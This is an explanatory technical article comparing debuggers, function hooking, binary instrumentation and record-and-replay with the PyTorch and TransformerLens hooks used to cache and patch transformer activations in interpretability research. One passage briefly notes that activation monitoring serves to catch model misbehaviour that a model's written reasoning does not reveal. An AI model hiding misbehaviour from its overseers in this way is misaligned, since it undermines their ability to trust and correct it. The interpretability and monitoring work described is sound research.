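# Debuggers, dynamic instrumentation and hooks as precedents for caching and patching neural network activations

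## Running programs, running networks and the comparison between them

A debugger is a program that lets a person pause another program while it runs, look at the values it holds, change some of them and let it continue. Programmers use debuggers to find faults in their own code, and binary analysts use them to work out what a finished program does without help from whoever wrote it.

Researchers now do something very similar with neural networks. They copy out the numbers a network computes on its way to an answer, and they overwrite some of them to find out which ones the answer depends on. Their field, mechanistic interpretability, started from the comparison with software. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described the aim as reverse engineering a network's computations, much as a programmer might turn a complicated binary back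 into readable source code.

### How a program runs

Source code is the text a programmer writes, in a language such as C. A processor cannot execute it directly, so a compiler translates it into a binary, a file of numbers that encode instructions for one family of processors. Each instruction is a small step, such as copying a value, adding two values, or jumping to a different instruction if the last result was zero. On the x86 chips found in most PCs, the two bytes B0 61 (in hexadecimal) put the number 97 into AL, which is a register, one of a small number of storage slots inside the processor. Assembly language writes the same instruction as MOV AL, 61h, which is easier to read but contains no more information. Neither form shows whether the 97 is a quantity or the letter "a", which has 97 as its standard character code. The programmer knew which it was, but the compiler did not have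 to record it.

A binary on a disk does nothing until the operating system loads it into memory and starts it. *The Abstraction*, a chapter of an operating systems textbook (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2019), lists what matters about a running program: the memory it can address, its registers and the files it has open. The memory holds both instructions and data. The registers include the program counter, which holds the location of the next instruction. Program state means the values of all the variables, memory and registers at one moment of a run.

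The chapter's example is xv6, a very small operating system. When xv6 stops a process, it saves eight registers to memory, then copies them back to resume the process where it left off. Debuggers rely on the same fact, that a program's state at any instant is a finite list of values. Anyone who can stop the program can therefore read or edit those values before resuming it.

The two broad ways to study a binary are static analysis, which means reading the code without running it, and dynamic analysis, which means running it and watching what happens. Suppose a program deletes files, but only on the first of April. An analyst who runs it in June will see nothing wrong, but could in principle find the date check by reading the code, though it may be hard to spot among millions of other instructions. Static analysis covers everything the program could do but doesn't show what it did on a given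 run. Dynamic analysis gives exact values, but only for the inputs that were tried. Most serious work mixes the two. According to *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, a set of notes on the website of the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, converting a binary to assembly is easy, and the effort goes into understanding the assembly.

### How a network runs

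These networks are mostly transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer takes in text and produces a score for every possible next piece of text. One computation from input to output is called a forward pass.

A neural network uses two kinds of numbers when it runs. Training sets the weights, also called parameters, and they stay the same from one run to the next. The activations are the intermediate values, usually vectors, that the network computes during a forward pass, and they differ for every input.

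A forward pass begins by splitting the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. After that, leaving out some rescaling steps that most real models include, it goes like this:

```
x = W_E[token] + W_P[position]      start the stream
x = x + sum of head(x), all heads   attention layer
x = x + MLP(x)                      MLP layer
logits = W_U x                      one score per vocabulary item
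```

The two middle lines repeat, with fresh weights each time. GPT-3 has 96 such layers.

The vector x is the residual stream. Each token position has one, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. It has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Layers change the stream only by addition, so whatever one layer writes stays until a later layer writes something that cancels it.

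Attention heads move information between positions. A head multiplies the stream at each position j by a matrix to get a value vector v_j. To update position i, it takes a weighted average of the value vectors, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j. The weights A_ij sum to one and come from comparing the stream at position i with the stream at position j. The head then multiplies r_i by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at i. In GPT-type models, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

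The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron computes a single number from the stream. It then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result back into the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the stream into logits, the raw scores for each vocabulary item, and the softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities.

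*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits site, provides a worked example. The model has one attention layer, one MLP layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million weights. Its training text includes some academic titles in capitals. When the input is a title that ends partway through a word, at ACETYLCHOLIN, the last token is "IN" and the model correctly predicts "E".

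At the last position, the stream starts as a vector of 256 numbers, the sum of the embedding of "IN" and a vector for the position. It contains no information about the letters before "IN" until the attention heads add it from the earlier positions. The MLP layer takes the result as input and adds its own output to the stream, and W_U turns the total into 4,096 logits. This model has no rescaling steps, so every logit is exactly the sum of contributions from the starting vector, attention and the MLP layer.

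The starting vector gives its highest score to " Mrs", attention to "ely", and the MLP layer to "ATION", which would produce the non-word ACETYLCHOLINATION. "E" ranks first overall because it is the only continuation that scores fairly well on all three.

The same example shows what static analysis of a network looks like and why it is awkward. Multiplying the embedding matrix by the unembedding matrix shows, without running the model, that "IN" pushes most strongly towards "utions" as the next token. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set, and on real text the other contributions reliably outweigh it. Unlike a useless instruction in a binary, which can sit in a branch that never executes, a useless connection from "IN" enters the sum every time "IN" appears, so something else has to outweigh it.

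Similar cases occur throughout this model. When the researchers rewrote the whole network as direct connections of this kind, they found helpful and harmful ones across the entire range of sizes. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 0.01 nats. So a weight's size is a poor guide to whether it matters, and much of what someone reading the weights would have to examine does almost nothing. The model is tiny, and larger ones may differ, but the result partly explains why so much interpretability work is dynamic.

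### Olah's table

In an informal essay, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah, who leads much of this research at Anthropic, matched the parts of programs to the parts of networks as follows.

| Ordinary programs | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Program binary | Network parameters |
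| Virtual machine, processor or interpreter | Network architecture |
| Program state, memory | Layer representation, activations |
| Variable, memory location | Neuron, feature direction |

A feature direction is a direction in activation space that represents some property of the input, such as being in French. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) gives an earlier version of the comparison, in which the weights are assembly instructions and the neurons are roughly registers or variables.

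The table deliberately omits source code. Software developers write source code and compile it, but training goes straight from an objective to a set of parameters, with nothing like source code at any stage. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a recorded talk, Olah says that the goal of the field is to produce something like source code. This is stranger than ordinary reverse engineering, in which a binary analyst tries to recover a text that once existed, or at least the intentions behind it. A network may have no such text to recover, so the researcher has to hope that a readable description is possible anyway.

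Questions about understanding networks tend to be hard to pin down, so Olah's essay suggests asking the same question about ordinary reverse engineering first, where the answer is often clear, and then checking whether it carries over. His main example is the number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 4,096, there are more than 10^72 different prompts of twenty tokens, and it is hard to see how anybody could understand what a network does across all of them. But programs also accept astronomically many inputs, and people can understand them because the code is a description of the behaviour that does not grow with the number of inputs. A network's parameters are also a finite description, so reading them is at least not hopeless in principle.

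Olah thinks, based on this comparison, that understanding a network should be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large and complicated program. In the talk, he guesses that any interesting real network is harder to understand than the Linux kernel. He also argues from the comparison that the central task is to find the network's equivalent of variables.

The analogy works well as a source of questions but is weaker as evidence that the answers transfer, and Olah claims only that many of them plausibly do. The row that matches parameters to a binary is the loosest. The processor's manual defines each instruction in a binary, and B0 means the same thing wherever the processor executes it. No manual defines individual weights. A weight sets how strongly one activation affects another, which, as Olah points out, is uninformative until somebody knows what the two activations represent.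 Control flow also differs, because a program branches and loops depending on its data, whereas a standard transformer of the kind described above runs the same sequence of layers for any prompt.

A neural network runs inside an ordinary program, and its activations are arrays in that program's memory. A programmer can stop the program with a debugger and print them, which is why the tools carry over so easily. The analogy between programs and networks is needed only afterwards, to interpret the printed values.

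### Reading, recording and overwriting

Both kinds of investigator use instrumentation, meaning code or hardware support added to observe or alter a running system, for three basic operations.

Reading a value means retrieving one piece of the state at one point in a run. For a program, this might be the contents of AL just after the MOV instruction. For the small transformer, it might be the 256 numbers that attention adds at the position of "IN".

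Recording a run means saving a series of such values for later study. Programmers call the resulting record of events or values a trace. Interpretability researchers store activations from one forward pass in an activation cache, indexed by where in the network they arose.

Overwriting a value means changing the state and letting the computation continue. A programmer might set a variable to zero to see whether a crash goes away. A researcher might run the small transformer on a different title, use attention's output from that run to replace its output for ACETYLCHOLIN, and see how far the logit for "E" falls. Of the three operations, only overwriting tests directly whether a value makes a difference. Reading and recording can show that a value closely tracks the answer, but it can do so without influencing the answer.

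*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides any reverse engineering into breaking the object into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. Reading and recording help with the descriptions, and overwriting helps with the tests. But someone must choose the parts before reading, recording or overwriting them, and Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks do not divide naturally into their architectural components. A single neuron or attention head often responds to several unrelated things.

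### Cheap access to unlabelled values

In one respect interpretability researchers are extraordinarily lucky. Voss and colleagues compare their position with that of neuroscientists, who are still working to map which neurons in a brain connect to which, and who would presumably give a great deal to know the strengths of the connections as well. For an artificial network those strengths are sitting in a file. Anyone who holds the file can also observe every activation. (Outsiders who can only send prompts to a company's model cannot.)

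Researchers who record a network's activations get a very large quantity of unlabelled numbers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call activations rich in information but opaque to a human reader, and they train a separate pair of models to translate them into text. Researchers disagree about how bad the labelling problem is. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its early evidence and that most neurons are legible as they stand. From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job. He offers this as a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on the threshold for what counts as one job. Even if he is right, the network does not come with names for its neurons,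 so somebody still has to look at what activates each one in order to name it.

Two of the leading interpretability teams have stepped back from trying to recover something like source code from neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team has turned from ambitious reverse engineering to more immediately useful problems. Anthropic's team has made a similar move, which *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains partly by the need to catch misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning does not reveal. That kind of monitoring inspects activations directly, so researchers need access to them as much as before.

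Binary analysts developed their methods with only partial access to the systems they studied, and that access was often hard to get, but a manual defined the instructions those systems ran. Interpretability researchers can easily access almost everything inside a neural network, but nobody has defined what its internal values mean. This difference raises the question of how much of the older craft still applies when the main difficulty is interpreting values rather than obtaining them.

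## Breakpoints, function hooks and forward hooks

To read or overwrite a value in a running system, an investigator has to take control after the value is computed and before the system uses it. A debugger does this with a breakpoint, a marked place in a program where execution stops and control passes to the debugger. A hook is a function that runs when execution reaches a chosen place, and it can read or replace the data there without stopping the program. Binary analysts use both, while interpretability researchers almost always use hooks.

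### Stopping a program with one byte

Operating systems keep programs out of each other's memory, so a debugger has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system. On Linux it uses a system call named ptrace. The debugger either starts the target program or attaches to one that is already running, which the kernel allows only if the debugger has permission. After that, the debugger can read and write the target's memory and registers whenever the target is stopped.

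Debuggers stop a program at a particular instruction by editing the program, because running it one instruction at a time and checking the program counter after each is too slow. NYU's *Class 22 CS 202* (2025), a set of lecture notes on operating systems, puts the time at about a microsecond per step, which makes a modern processor run like a 1 MHz one.

Suppose the bytes B0 61, the instruction MOV AL, 61h, sit at address 1000, and somebody wants to stop just before they run.

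1. The debugger reads the byte at address 1000, which is B0, and saves it.
2. It writes CC there, so that memory now holds CC 61, and asks the kernel to let the program run.
3. The program runs at full speed until the program counter reaches 1000. CC encodes an instruction called int 3, which makes the processor trap, meaning that it leaves the program and jumps to a routine in the kernel.
4. The kernel suspends the program and issues a signal, SIGTRAP. The debugger has been waiting in a system call named waitpid, which now returns with the reason for the stop.
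5. The debugger reads the program counter to find out which breakpoint the program hit. The counter holds 1001, because the processor has already executed the one-byte int 3.

While the program is stopped, the user can inspect or change any part of its state. Resuming is more complicated than stopping because the original instruction has not run yet and the breakpoint has overwritten its first byte.

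6. The debugger writes B0 back and moves the program counter back to 1000. Without the second correction, the processor would carry on from 1001 and treat 61, the tail of the old instruction, as an instruction in its own right.
7. It asks the kernel for a single step. The kernel sets a flag that makes the processor trap again after one instruction, so MOV AL, 61h runs and nothing else does.
8. It writes CC at 1000 again and lets the program continue.

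The scheme depends on int 3 fitting into one byte. x86 instructions are 1 to 15 bytes long, and the other int instructions take two bytes, CD followed by a number. A two-byte breakpoint placed on a one-byte instruction would overwrite the start of the next instruction, and a program that jumped to that next instruction would execute the breakpoint's second byte as code. Intel therefore gave int 3 its own one-byte form.

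Between steps 6 and 8, the breakpoint is missing from memory. All the threads of a program (its parallel strands of execution) share one copy of the code, so another thread can run through address 1000 without stopping during that interval unless the debugger pauses it.

### Watching a memory location

A watchpoint stops the program whenever anything accesses a chosen memory address. This helps when a programmer knows that a variable ends up with a wrong value but not which instruction puts it there. Intel's processors can hold four such addresses, one in each of the registers DR0 to DR3. DR7 sets whether the watched area is 1, 2, 4 or 8 bytes long, and DR6 records which address caused the stop.

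The processor checks watchpoints itself, so they barely slow the program, but it supports only four at a time. To watch more locations, a debugger can single-step the program and decode every instruction to see what memory it accesses. It can also have the kernel block access to a whole page of memory, then handle a fault each time the program uses anything on that page, including variables that aren't being watched. Both methods are slow, and NYU's notes recommend using only a few watchpoints at a time.

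The same four registers can also trigger when an instruction executes. A breakpoint set this way doesn't modify the code, but it occupies one of the registers.

### Hooking a function

Each time a program hits a breakpoint, control passes to the kernel, then to another process, and back. That's fast enough for a person inspecting the program, but too slow for a tool that intercepts thousands of calls a second. In *Detours*, Hunt and Brubacher (1999) described a faster method, which they had built at Microsoft Research to instrument Windows programs whose source code they didn't have.

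Their library copies whole instructions from the start of the target function into a separate block of memory, called a trampoline, until it has copied at least five bytes. Five bytes is the length of a jump instruction. It ends the trampoline with a jump to the first instruction that it did not copy, and then writes a jump to the user's own function over the start of the target. If the target begins with instructions A and B, which fill five bytes between them, and continues with C, the result looks like this:

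```
target:      jump to detour
             C ...
detour:      the user's code
trampoline:  A
             B
             jump to C
```

Any call to the target now goes to the detour, which receives the arguments. The detour can change them, call the original function through the trampoline, change the result, or skip the original. Earlier tools could run extra code before a function, but as far as Hunt and Brubacher knew, theirs was the first to keep the original function available for the new code to call.

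On a 200 MHz Pentium Pro, a call to an empty function took 0.113 microseconds directly, 0.145 through a detour, and about 230 microseconds when intercepted with a breakpoint.

A function shorter than five bytes has no room for the jump, so Detours fails with an error. The user also has to make sure that no other thread is running during the edit, since it might be partway through the instructions that the library is replacing. According to comments in *interception win*, the Windows hooking code in the LLVM compiler project, such techniques are safe only under assumptions about how the compiler generated the code.

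Frida is a present-day tool of this kind. Frida's *Welcome* page calls it a dynamic code instrumentation toolkit, and it lets a user inject snippets of JavaScript into running programs on Windows, Linux, Android, iOS and several other systems. In the worked example in Frida's *Functions*, a small C program counts upwards and passes the count once a second to a function f, which prints it. The function sits at address 0x400544, and this script overwrites its argument:

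```
Interceptor.attach(ptr("0x400544"), {
  onEnter(args) { args[0] = ptr("1337"); }
});
```

The program prints 1281 and 1282, then 1337 four times. After the user detaches Frida, the program prints 1287. The counter had kept rising because the hook replaced only the copy of the number passed to f.

Trampolines can disrupt backtraces and exception handling. A backtrace, the list of which function called which, relies on records that compilers produce, and code that a tool generates at runtime doesn't come with them. As oleavr (2026) reported in *Frida 17.10.0 Released*, Frida now supplies what backtraces and exceptions need to pass through its trampolines.

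### A forward hook in PyTorch

Most researchers run neural networks in PyTorch, a Python library. A PyTorch network is made of modules. Each module is an object that holds some weights and has a method named forward, which computes the module's output from its input. An attention layer is a module, and so is the whole network that contains it.

To hook a module, a researcher calls its register_forward_hook method with a function of their own. PyTorch adds the function to a dictionary that belongs to the module, and returns a handle that can later remove it. Nothing else happens until the network runs. When it does, PyTorch's source code handles each call to a module roughly like this:

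```
result = module.forward(x)
for hook in module.forward_hooks:
    new = hook(module, x, result)
    if new is not None:
        result = new
return result
```

A forward hook runs after a module has computed its output and before the next module receives it. If the hook returns None, PyTorch passes on the original output. If it returns a tensor (an array of numbers), that tensor replaces the output, and the rest of the network computes with it. If a module has several hooks, each receives the output as the previous hook left it.

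A forward hook runs after the module has processed its input, so it can't change that computation. PyTorch has a separate pre-hook, which runs before forward and can replace the input. *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* attaches one forward hook to every module, but the documentation says it is only for debugging and profiling.

A common mistake is to call module.forward(x) directly instead of module(x), which bypasses the loop above, so no hook runs. People also often overlook that a hook editing the tensor in place changes it for everything downstream, even if the hook returns None, because there is only one copy of the array.

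Detours intercepts functions that nobody designed for interception, so it has to rewrite their code and add a trampoline. PyTorch's developers built interception points into modules, so hooks don't require either step. However, hooks work only at a module's inputs and outputs. A typical attention module computes the output of every head inside a single forward method, so a hook on that module receives only the combined result.

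### Giving the places names

TransformerLens, an open-source library for interpretability research, gets around this with an object called HookPoint. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes a HookPoint as a named module that returns its input unchanged and can be placed wherever a researcher might want to look. Because it is a module, PyTorch's ordinary hooks work on it.

With GPT-2 small already loaded as `model`, the following code reads one activation and sets the output of one attention head to zero.

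```
saved = {}

def read(act, hook):
    saved[hook.name] = act.clone()

def zero_head_3(z, hook):
    z[:, :, 3, :] = 0
    return z

logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    "ACETYLCHOLIN",
    fwd_hooks=[
        ("blocks.5.hook_resid_post", read),
        ("blocks.5.attn.hook_z", zero_head_3),
    ],
)
```

The first name refers to the residual stream after layer 5, and `read` copies it without returning anything, so the run is unaffected. The second refers to the weighted averages of value vectors that the heads of layer 5 compute, before the output matrix. That tensor has four indices, for the prompt, the token position, the head and the component of the vector, so the assignment wipes out head 3 at every position. (Python counts from zero, so this is the fourth head of the sixth layer.)

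The two hooks run in the order of the model's computation, regardless of their order in the list. Attention runs before the end of the layer, so the residual stream that `read` saves is already missing head 3's contribution. Saving the undisturbed value requires a separate run. A related function, `run_with_cache`, saves the value at every hook point in a single run.

### What carries over

| | Software breakpoint | Detours or Frida hook | PyTorch forward hook |
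|---|---|---|---|
| Where it takes control | Before any chosen instruction | Usually at the start of a function | After a module computes its output |
| Effect on the code | Overwrites one byte | Overwrites the first few instructions | None |
| Does execution stop? | Yes, until the debugger resumes it | No, the hook runs in line | No, the hook runs in line |
| How the user specifies the place | An address, or a name from the symbol table | An address, or a name that the binary exports | A module, or a name such as blocks.5.attn.hook_z |

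A forward hook is much closer to Detours than to a breakpoint, and in most respects it is easier to use. It has no limit like the one imposed by the four debug registers, so a researcher can hook every layer at once if there is enough memory for the results. Researchers also have little need for watchpoints, because the architecture already determines which components write to which activation.

Something does get lost, though. Programmers often set a breakpoint simply to find out whether the program ever gets to a certain line. Because a standard transformer never branches, every hook fires on every prompt, and the fact that it fired is no information at all. (Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLP blocks, are a partial exception.)

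The bigger loss is the conditional breakpoint. In gdb, the usual debugger on Linux, a programmer can type `break pay.c:40 if balance < 0`. The debugger sets an ordinary breakpoint at line 40, reads the variable `balance` at each hit, and resumes the program unless the value is negative. It can find the variable because the compiler, on request, writes into the binary a symbol table that maps the names of variables and functions to addresses. According to NYU's notes, symbols are a best effort. An optimising compiler may never store a variable in memory, or may use one slot for several variables, and then the debugger can't always find the value.

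The condition is easy to reproduce in a network because a hook is ordinary Python and can contain a line such as `if act[0, -1, 200] > 5`. But a network has no symbol table, and the string `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` identifies only a place in the architecture, much as AL identifies a register. A researcher who wants to pause whenever the model treats its input as French has to find a direction that tracks French text, choose a threshold, and test both on examples. The resulting estimate will sometimes be wrong, and researchers have to produce a new one for the next model.

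### How each one breaks

A program can detect a breakpoint because the breakpoint changes its code. Raymond Chen (2024), in *Debugger breakpoints are usually implemented by patching the in-memory copy*, explains that debuggers hide this change from users by showing them the original byte when they inspect the code. But a program that reads its own code, to compute a checksum for example, finds CC where B0 should be. Setting a breakpoint on data by mistake can cause worse problems. The data is never executed, so the program doesn't stop there, and it reads CC as if it were part of a number.

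This is a simple case of the probe effect, which is any change that instrumentation causes in the system it observes. A forward hook that only reads activations avoids this form of the effect, because a transformer has no operation that inspects the Python code around it and so computes the same activations with or without the hook.

Hooks can fail on optimised code. A compiler can copy the body of a short function into the places that call it, and a hook at the start of the original function then never runs. For programs that run on a Java virtual machine, Frida's *JavaScript API* includes a function that forces the machine to interpret everything, because optimisations can otherwise bypass hooks. The equivalent in a network is the fused kernel, a routine on the graphics processor that carries out several steps at once without storing the results in between. Fast attention routines work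 like this and never write out the full table of attention weights, so a hook can't read it. A researcher who wants those weights has to switch to a slower implementation that computes them step by step.

PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, can also silently miss changes to hooks. It used to ignore hooks altogether, according to *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support* (Constable, 2023, updated January 2026). It now runs hooks that were in place before compilation, but by default it doesn't check whether anyone has added or removed hooks since, because the check slows the model down. A researcher could remove the hook that zeroes head 3, run the compiled model again and get results with the head still zeroed and no error message. Setting skip_nnmodule_hook_guards to False restores the check.

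Leftover hooks cause the same problem even without a compiler. In the example above, run_with_hooks removes both hooks when the run ends. If a researcher instead attaches the head 3 hook with add_hook and forgets about it, every later run in that session will lack head 3, including the intended baseline. The outputs will probably still look reasonable, because a model can often work without one head. TransformerLens has a function that clears such hooks and a way to confine them to a block of code. *TDHook* (Poupart, 2025) describes a rival library that takes a similar approach, removing its hooks automatically at the end of the block. According to Poupart, most interpretability libraries are built on PyTorch's hooks, so the hazard is general.

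Text generation brings another complication. A language model normally processes the whole prompt in one forward pass, the prefill, and then runs once more for each new token, reusing stored results for the earlier positions. With a prompt of 20 tokens, a hook first receives a tensor with 20 positions and after that a series of tensors with one position each. Suppose the researcher wants to zero an activation at position 7:

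- `z[:, 7] = 0` works on the prompt and crashes at the first new token, which has no position 7.
- `z[:, 7:8] = 0` works on the prompt and does nothing afterwards, which is probably what the researcher wanted.
- `z[:, -1] = 0`, meant for the last token of the prompt, also hits every token that the model generates.

So the hook has to distinguish the two phases, and the choice of phase limits what an experiment can find. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, studied Qwen3 models, which can either write out their reasoning before answering or answer at once. He collected cases where a model obeyed an instruction in one mode and broke it in the other. He then copied activations from the successful run into the failing one, at prompt positions only, and let the model regenerate its whole answer.

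Of the failures on instructions about exact form, such as using no commas, 52% were repaired by at least one of these patches to an attention or MLP layer. The figure was 31% for instructions that need planning, such as reaching a set number of words. He suggests that planning may depend more on computation during the written reasoning, which hooks confined to the prompt can't reach. That's plausible, but the comparison is uneven because the planning patches copied activations from the reasoning mode to the direct mode, while the others did the reverse. There were also only 59 planning failures.

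### The original model or a copy

Until this year, TransformerLens usually loaded a model such as GPT-2 or Llama by copying its published weights into the library's own general-purpose transformer, HookedTransformer, which had HookPoints built in. Researchers were therefore examining a reimplementation rather than the original model, but they could use the same analysis code, with the same hook names, on every model.

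The drawback was that someone had to rewrite each new architecture inside the library. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, the 17 April release announcement, Larson (2026) called any difference from the standard Hugging Face version "a latent source of bugs". Larson, who became the main maintainer in February, also reports that support for new models lagged behind the field. In debugging terms, the old method amounted to rewriting a program with extra print statements and then studying the rewrite.

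TransformerLens 3.0 wraps the Hugging Face model without changing it. For each architecture, code called an adapter records which part of the original corresponds to attention, which to the MLP and so on, and attaches hook points there. A test suite compares the wrapped model's outputs with the original's. TransformerLens covered roughly two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out, and the new system launched with 48 architectures and about 9,000 models.

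The old loader also changed the weights by default. Real transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it. In GPT-2 the formula is

LN(x) = γ · (x − mean(x)) / sd(x) + β

where training sets the vectors γ and β. The loader multiplied γ into the weight matrices that come next and moved β into their biases, which are constants that a layer adds. Since the formula subtracts the mean of x anyway, the loader also removed the mean from everything that layers write to the stream. It shifted the unembedding matrix so that the logits at each position average zero, which leaves the probabilities as they were.

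Apart from rounding, the altered model makes the same predictions as the original, and the changes simplify some analyses, such as working out how much each head contributes to a logit, because γ no longer has to be accounted for separately. But the model's internal activations differ from the original's. Poupart could not reproduce TransformerLens's caching exactly in his own library, and he attributes this to these modifications.

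The changes can also alter the result of an experiment. In GPT-2, each head adds a constant vector b to all its value vectors. The attention weights sum to one, so the head's result is b plus a part that depends on the text. The old loader moved the contribution of b out of the head and into the bias of the whole attention layer. With the published weights, `z[:, :, 3, :] = 0` deletes both parts, but in the altered copy it deletes only the text-dependent part, and the contribution of b remains in the layer's bias. The two ablations will generally produce different logits.

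None of this was secret. Findings that depend only on a model's predictions are unaffected, but those that depend on the length of an activation vector, or on the effect of setting one to zero, are worth checking again on the original weights. TransformerLens 3.0 keeps those weights by default. However, its migration guide tells people whose older code relies on the processed weights to call enable_compatibility_mode(), which applies all the old changes again unless the user adds no_processing=True.

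## Recording a whole run: traces, replay and activation caches

Breakpoints and hooks suit an investigator who already knows where to look. Someone who doesn't would rather record the entire run and search the record afterwards. With a program, they can either log everything as it happens, or log only what can't be recomputed and rerun the program to recover the rest.

### Translating a program as it runs

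A tool that logs every memory write has to run its own code at a large share of a program's instructions. Breakpoints are far too slow for this, and Detours can't do it because its jump is longer than many x86 instructions. Dynamic binary instrumentation avoids both problems by running an altered copy of the code and leaving the original unchanged.

In *Pin* (2005), Luk, Cohn and colleagues described a tool of this kind that they had built at Intel. Pin takes control before the program's first instruction and reads a block, a straight run of instructions ending in a jump. It passes the block to the user's code, which specifies where to insert calls to a recording function. Pin then compiles a copy of the block with those calls, stores it in an area of memory called the code cache, and runs it. When the copy jumps to code that Pin hasn't compiled yet, control returns to Pin, which compiles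 the next block.

Suppose the program contains a loop that fills an array, and the user wants a trace of every write to memory:

```
original                  copy in the code cache
                          call record(1000, ebx, 4)
1000: mov [ebx], eax      mov [ebx], eax
1002: add ebx, 4          add ebx, 4
1005: cmp ebx, ecx        cmp ebx, ecx
1007: jne 1000            jne (start of the copy)
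```

If the loop runs a million times, Pin translates it once and the copy calls `record` a million times. Each call adds a line to the trace with the address of the instruction, the address it wrote to and the number of bytes. Pin leaves the original code in memory unchanged, so a program that computes its own checksum still gets the right result. Pin covers only the program's own code, so following a run into the kernel requires a different tracer, such as DTrace.

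Much of the overhead comes from preventing the recording code from interfering with the program. In the loop above, `cmp` leaves its result in a flags register and `jne` reads it. Recording code that runs between them, even an instruction that adds one to a counter, would overwrite the flags and could make the program take the wrong branch. Saving the flags before every insertion and restoring them afterwards is safe but slow on x86.

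Luk and colleagues measured this with a tool that counts how often each block runs. On a standard set of integer benchmarks, the simplest version made programs 10.4 times slower. Putting the counting code directly into the block instead of calling a function reduced the slowdown to 7.8 times. Saving the flags only if the program would read them again reduced it to 2.8, and moving the counting code to the spot in each block where it added the least overhead reduced it to 2.5. Most of the original slowdown therefore came from function calls and unnecessary flag saving rather than from counting.

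DynamoRIO, which came slightly earlier, shows how much the code cache matters. *An Infrastructure for Adaptive Dynamic Optimization* (Bruening, Garnett and Amarasinghe, 2003) starts from plain emulation, which decodes each instruction every time it runs and was about 300 times slower than normal execution. On a chess program, caching translated blocks cut the slowdown to 26 times. Letting blocks jump straight to each other, without going back through DynamoRIO, cut it to 2.0 times, and joining blocks that often run in sequence cut it to 1.7 times.

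Valgrind takes code apart more thoroughly, breaking each instruction into small explicit operations, letting a tool add its own, and compiling the result back into machine code (Nethercote and Seward, 2007, *Valgrind*). Its best-known tool, Memcheck, keeps a second bit for every bit in the program's memory and registers to track whether the program has given the original bit a defined value. In one example, an instruction that loads a number from memory becomes 18 statements in Valgrind's internal language, 11 of which Memcheck adds.

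The two papers report these average slowdowns:

| What the tool does | Pin | DynamoRIO | Valgrind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Luk and colleagues) | 1.5× | 1.4× | 6.2× |
| Counts blocks (Luk and colleagues) | 2.5× | 5.1× | 8.3× |
| Nothing (Nethercote and Seward) | | | 4.3× |
| Counts instructions (Nethercote and Seward) | | | 8.8× |
| Memcheck (Nethercote and Seward) | | | 22.1× |

Pin's developers made the comparison between tools. Nethercote and Seward object that the Valgrind tool in that comparison called a function for every count, when it could have counted inline. They don't dispute that Valgrind is slower for simple jobs, since they designed it for elaborate tools like Memcheck.

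One of those elaborate tools, Redux, came close to what an interpretability researcher would want. It built a graph of the program's entire computation, in which a user could pick any value and see every earlier operation that had contributed to it. It was too slow for anything beyond toy programs. A neural network's architecture determines that graph before the model runs, but almost every earlier activation contributes something to every logit, so the graph alone doesn't narrow the search much.

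Even a fast tracer has to store its output. Recording eight bytes per instruction on a processor that executes two billion instructions a second would produce 16 GB of data every second.

### Logging only what can't be recomputed

Developers at Mozilla built a recorder called rr that writes far less data. O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017) observe in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* that processors are mostly deterministic, meaning that the same instruction applied to the same state gives the same result. If a recorder saves a program's starting state and everything unpredictable that happens to it afterwards, a second run can recompute the rest.

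They draw a boundary around the program and log whatever crosses it. For rr the boundary lies between the program and the kernel, and the log contains:

- the results of system calls, which are the program's requests to the kernel, for instance to read a file or receive data from the network;
- the moments at which signals arrived, and at which one thread gave way to another;
- the results of the few instructions that are unpredictable in themselves, such as RDTSC, which reads a clock inside the processor.

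Suppose a program reads a list of numbers from a file and sorts it. rr logs the bytes read from the file but not the sorting, even if that takes millions of instructions, because the same bytes will lead to the same steps on replay.

During replay, rr runs the program up to each system call, skips the call, and writes the result logged during recording into memory and registers. So the replayed program doesn't open files or send anything over the network.

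Threads make replay harder because when two threads on different processor cores write to the same variable, the outcome depends on small timing differences that nothing records. rr therefore runs only one thread at a time and logs when it switches between them.

The switch has to happen at exactly the same point in the replay, and that point is hard to identify. Counting instructions doesn't work, because the processors' counters sometimes count an instruction twice when the kernel interrupts it. O'Callahan and colleagues found only one reliable counter on Intel's chips, which counts conditional branches. rr identifies a point by that count and the contents of the registers. In a few cases this was still ambiguous for debugging backwards, so the team added some data from the stack, the memory where a program keeps track of its function calls.

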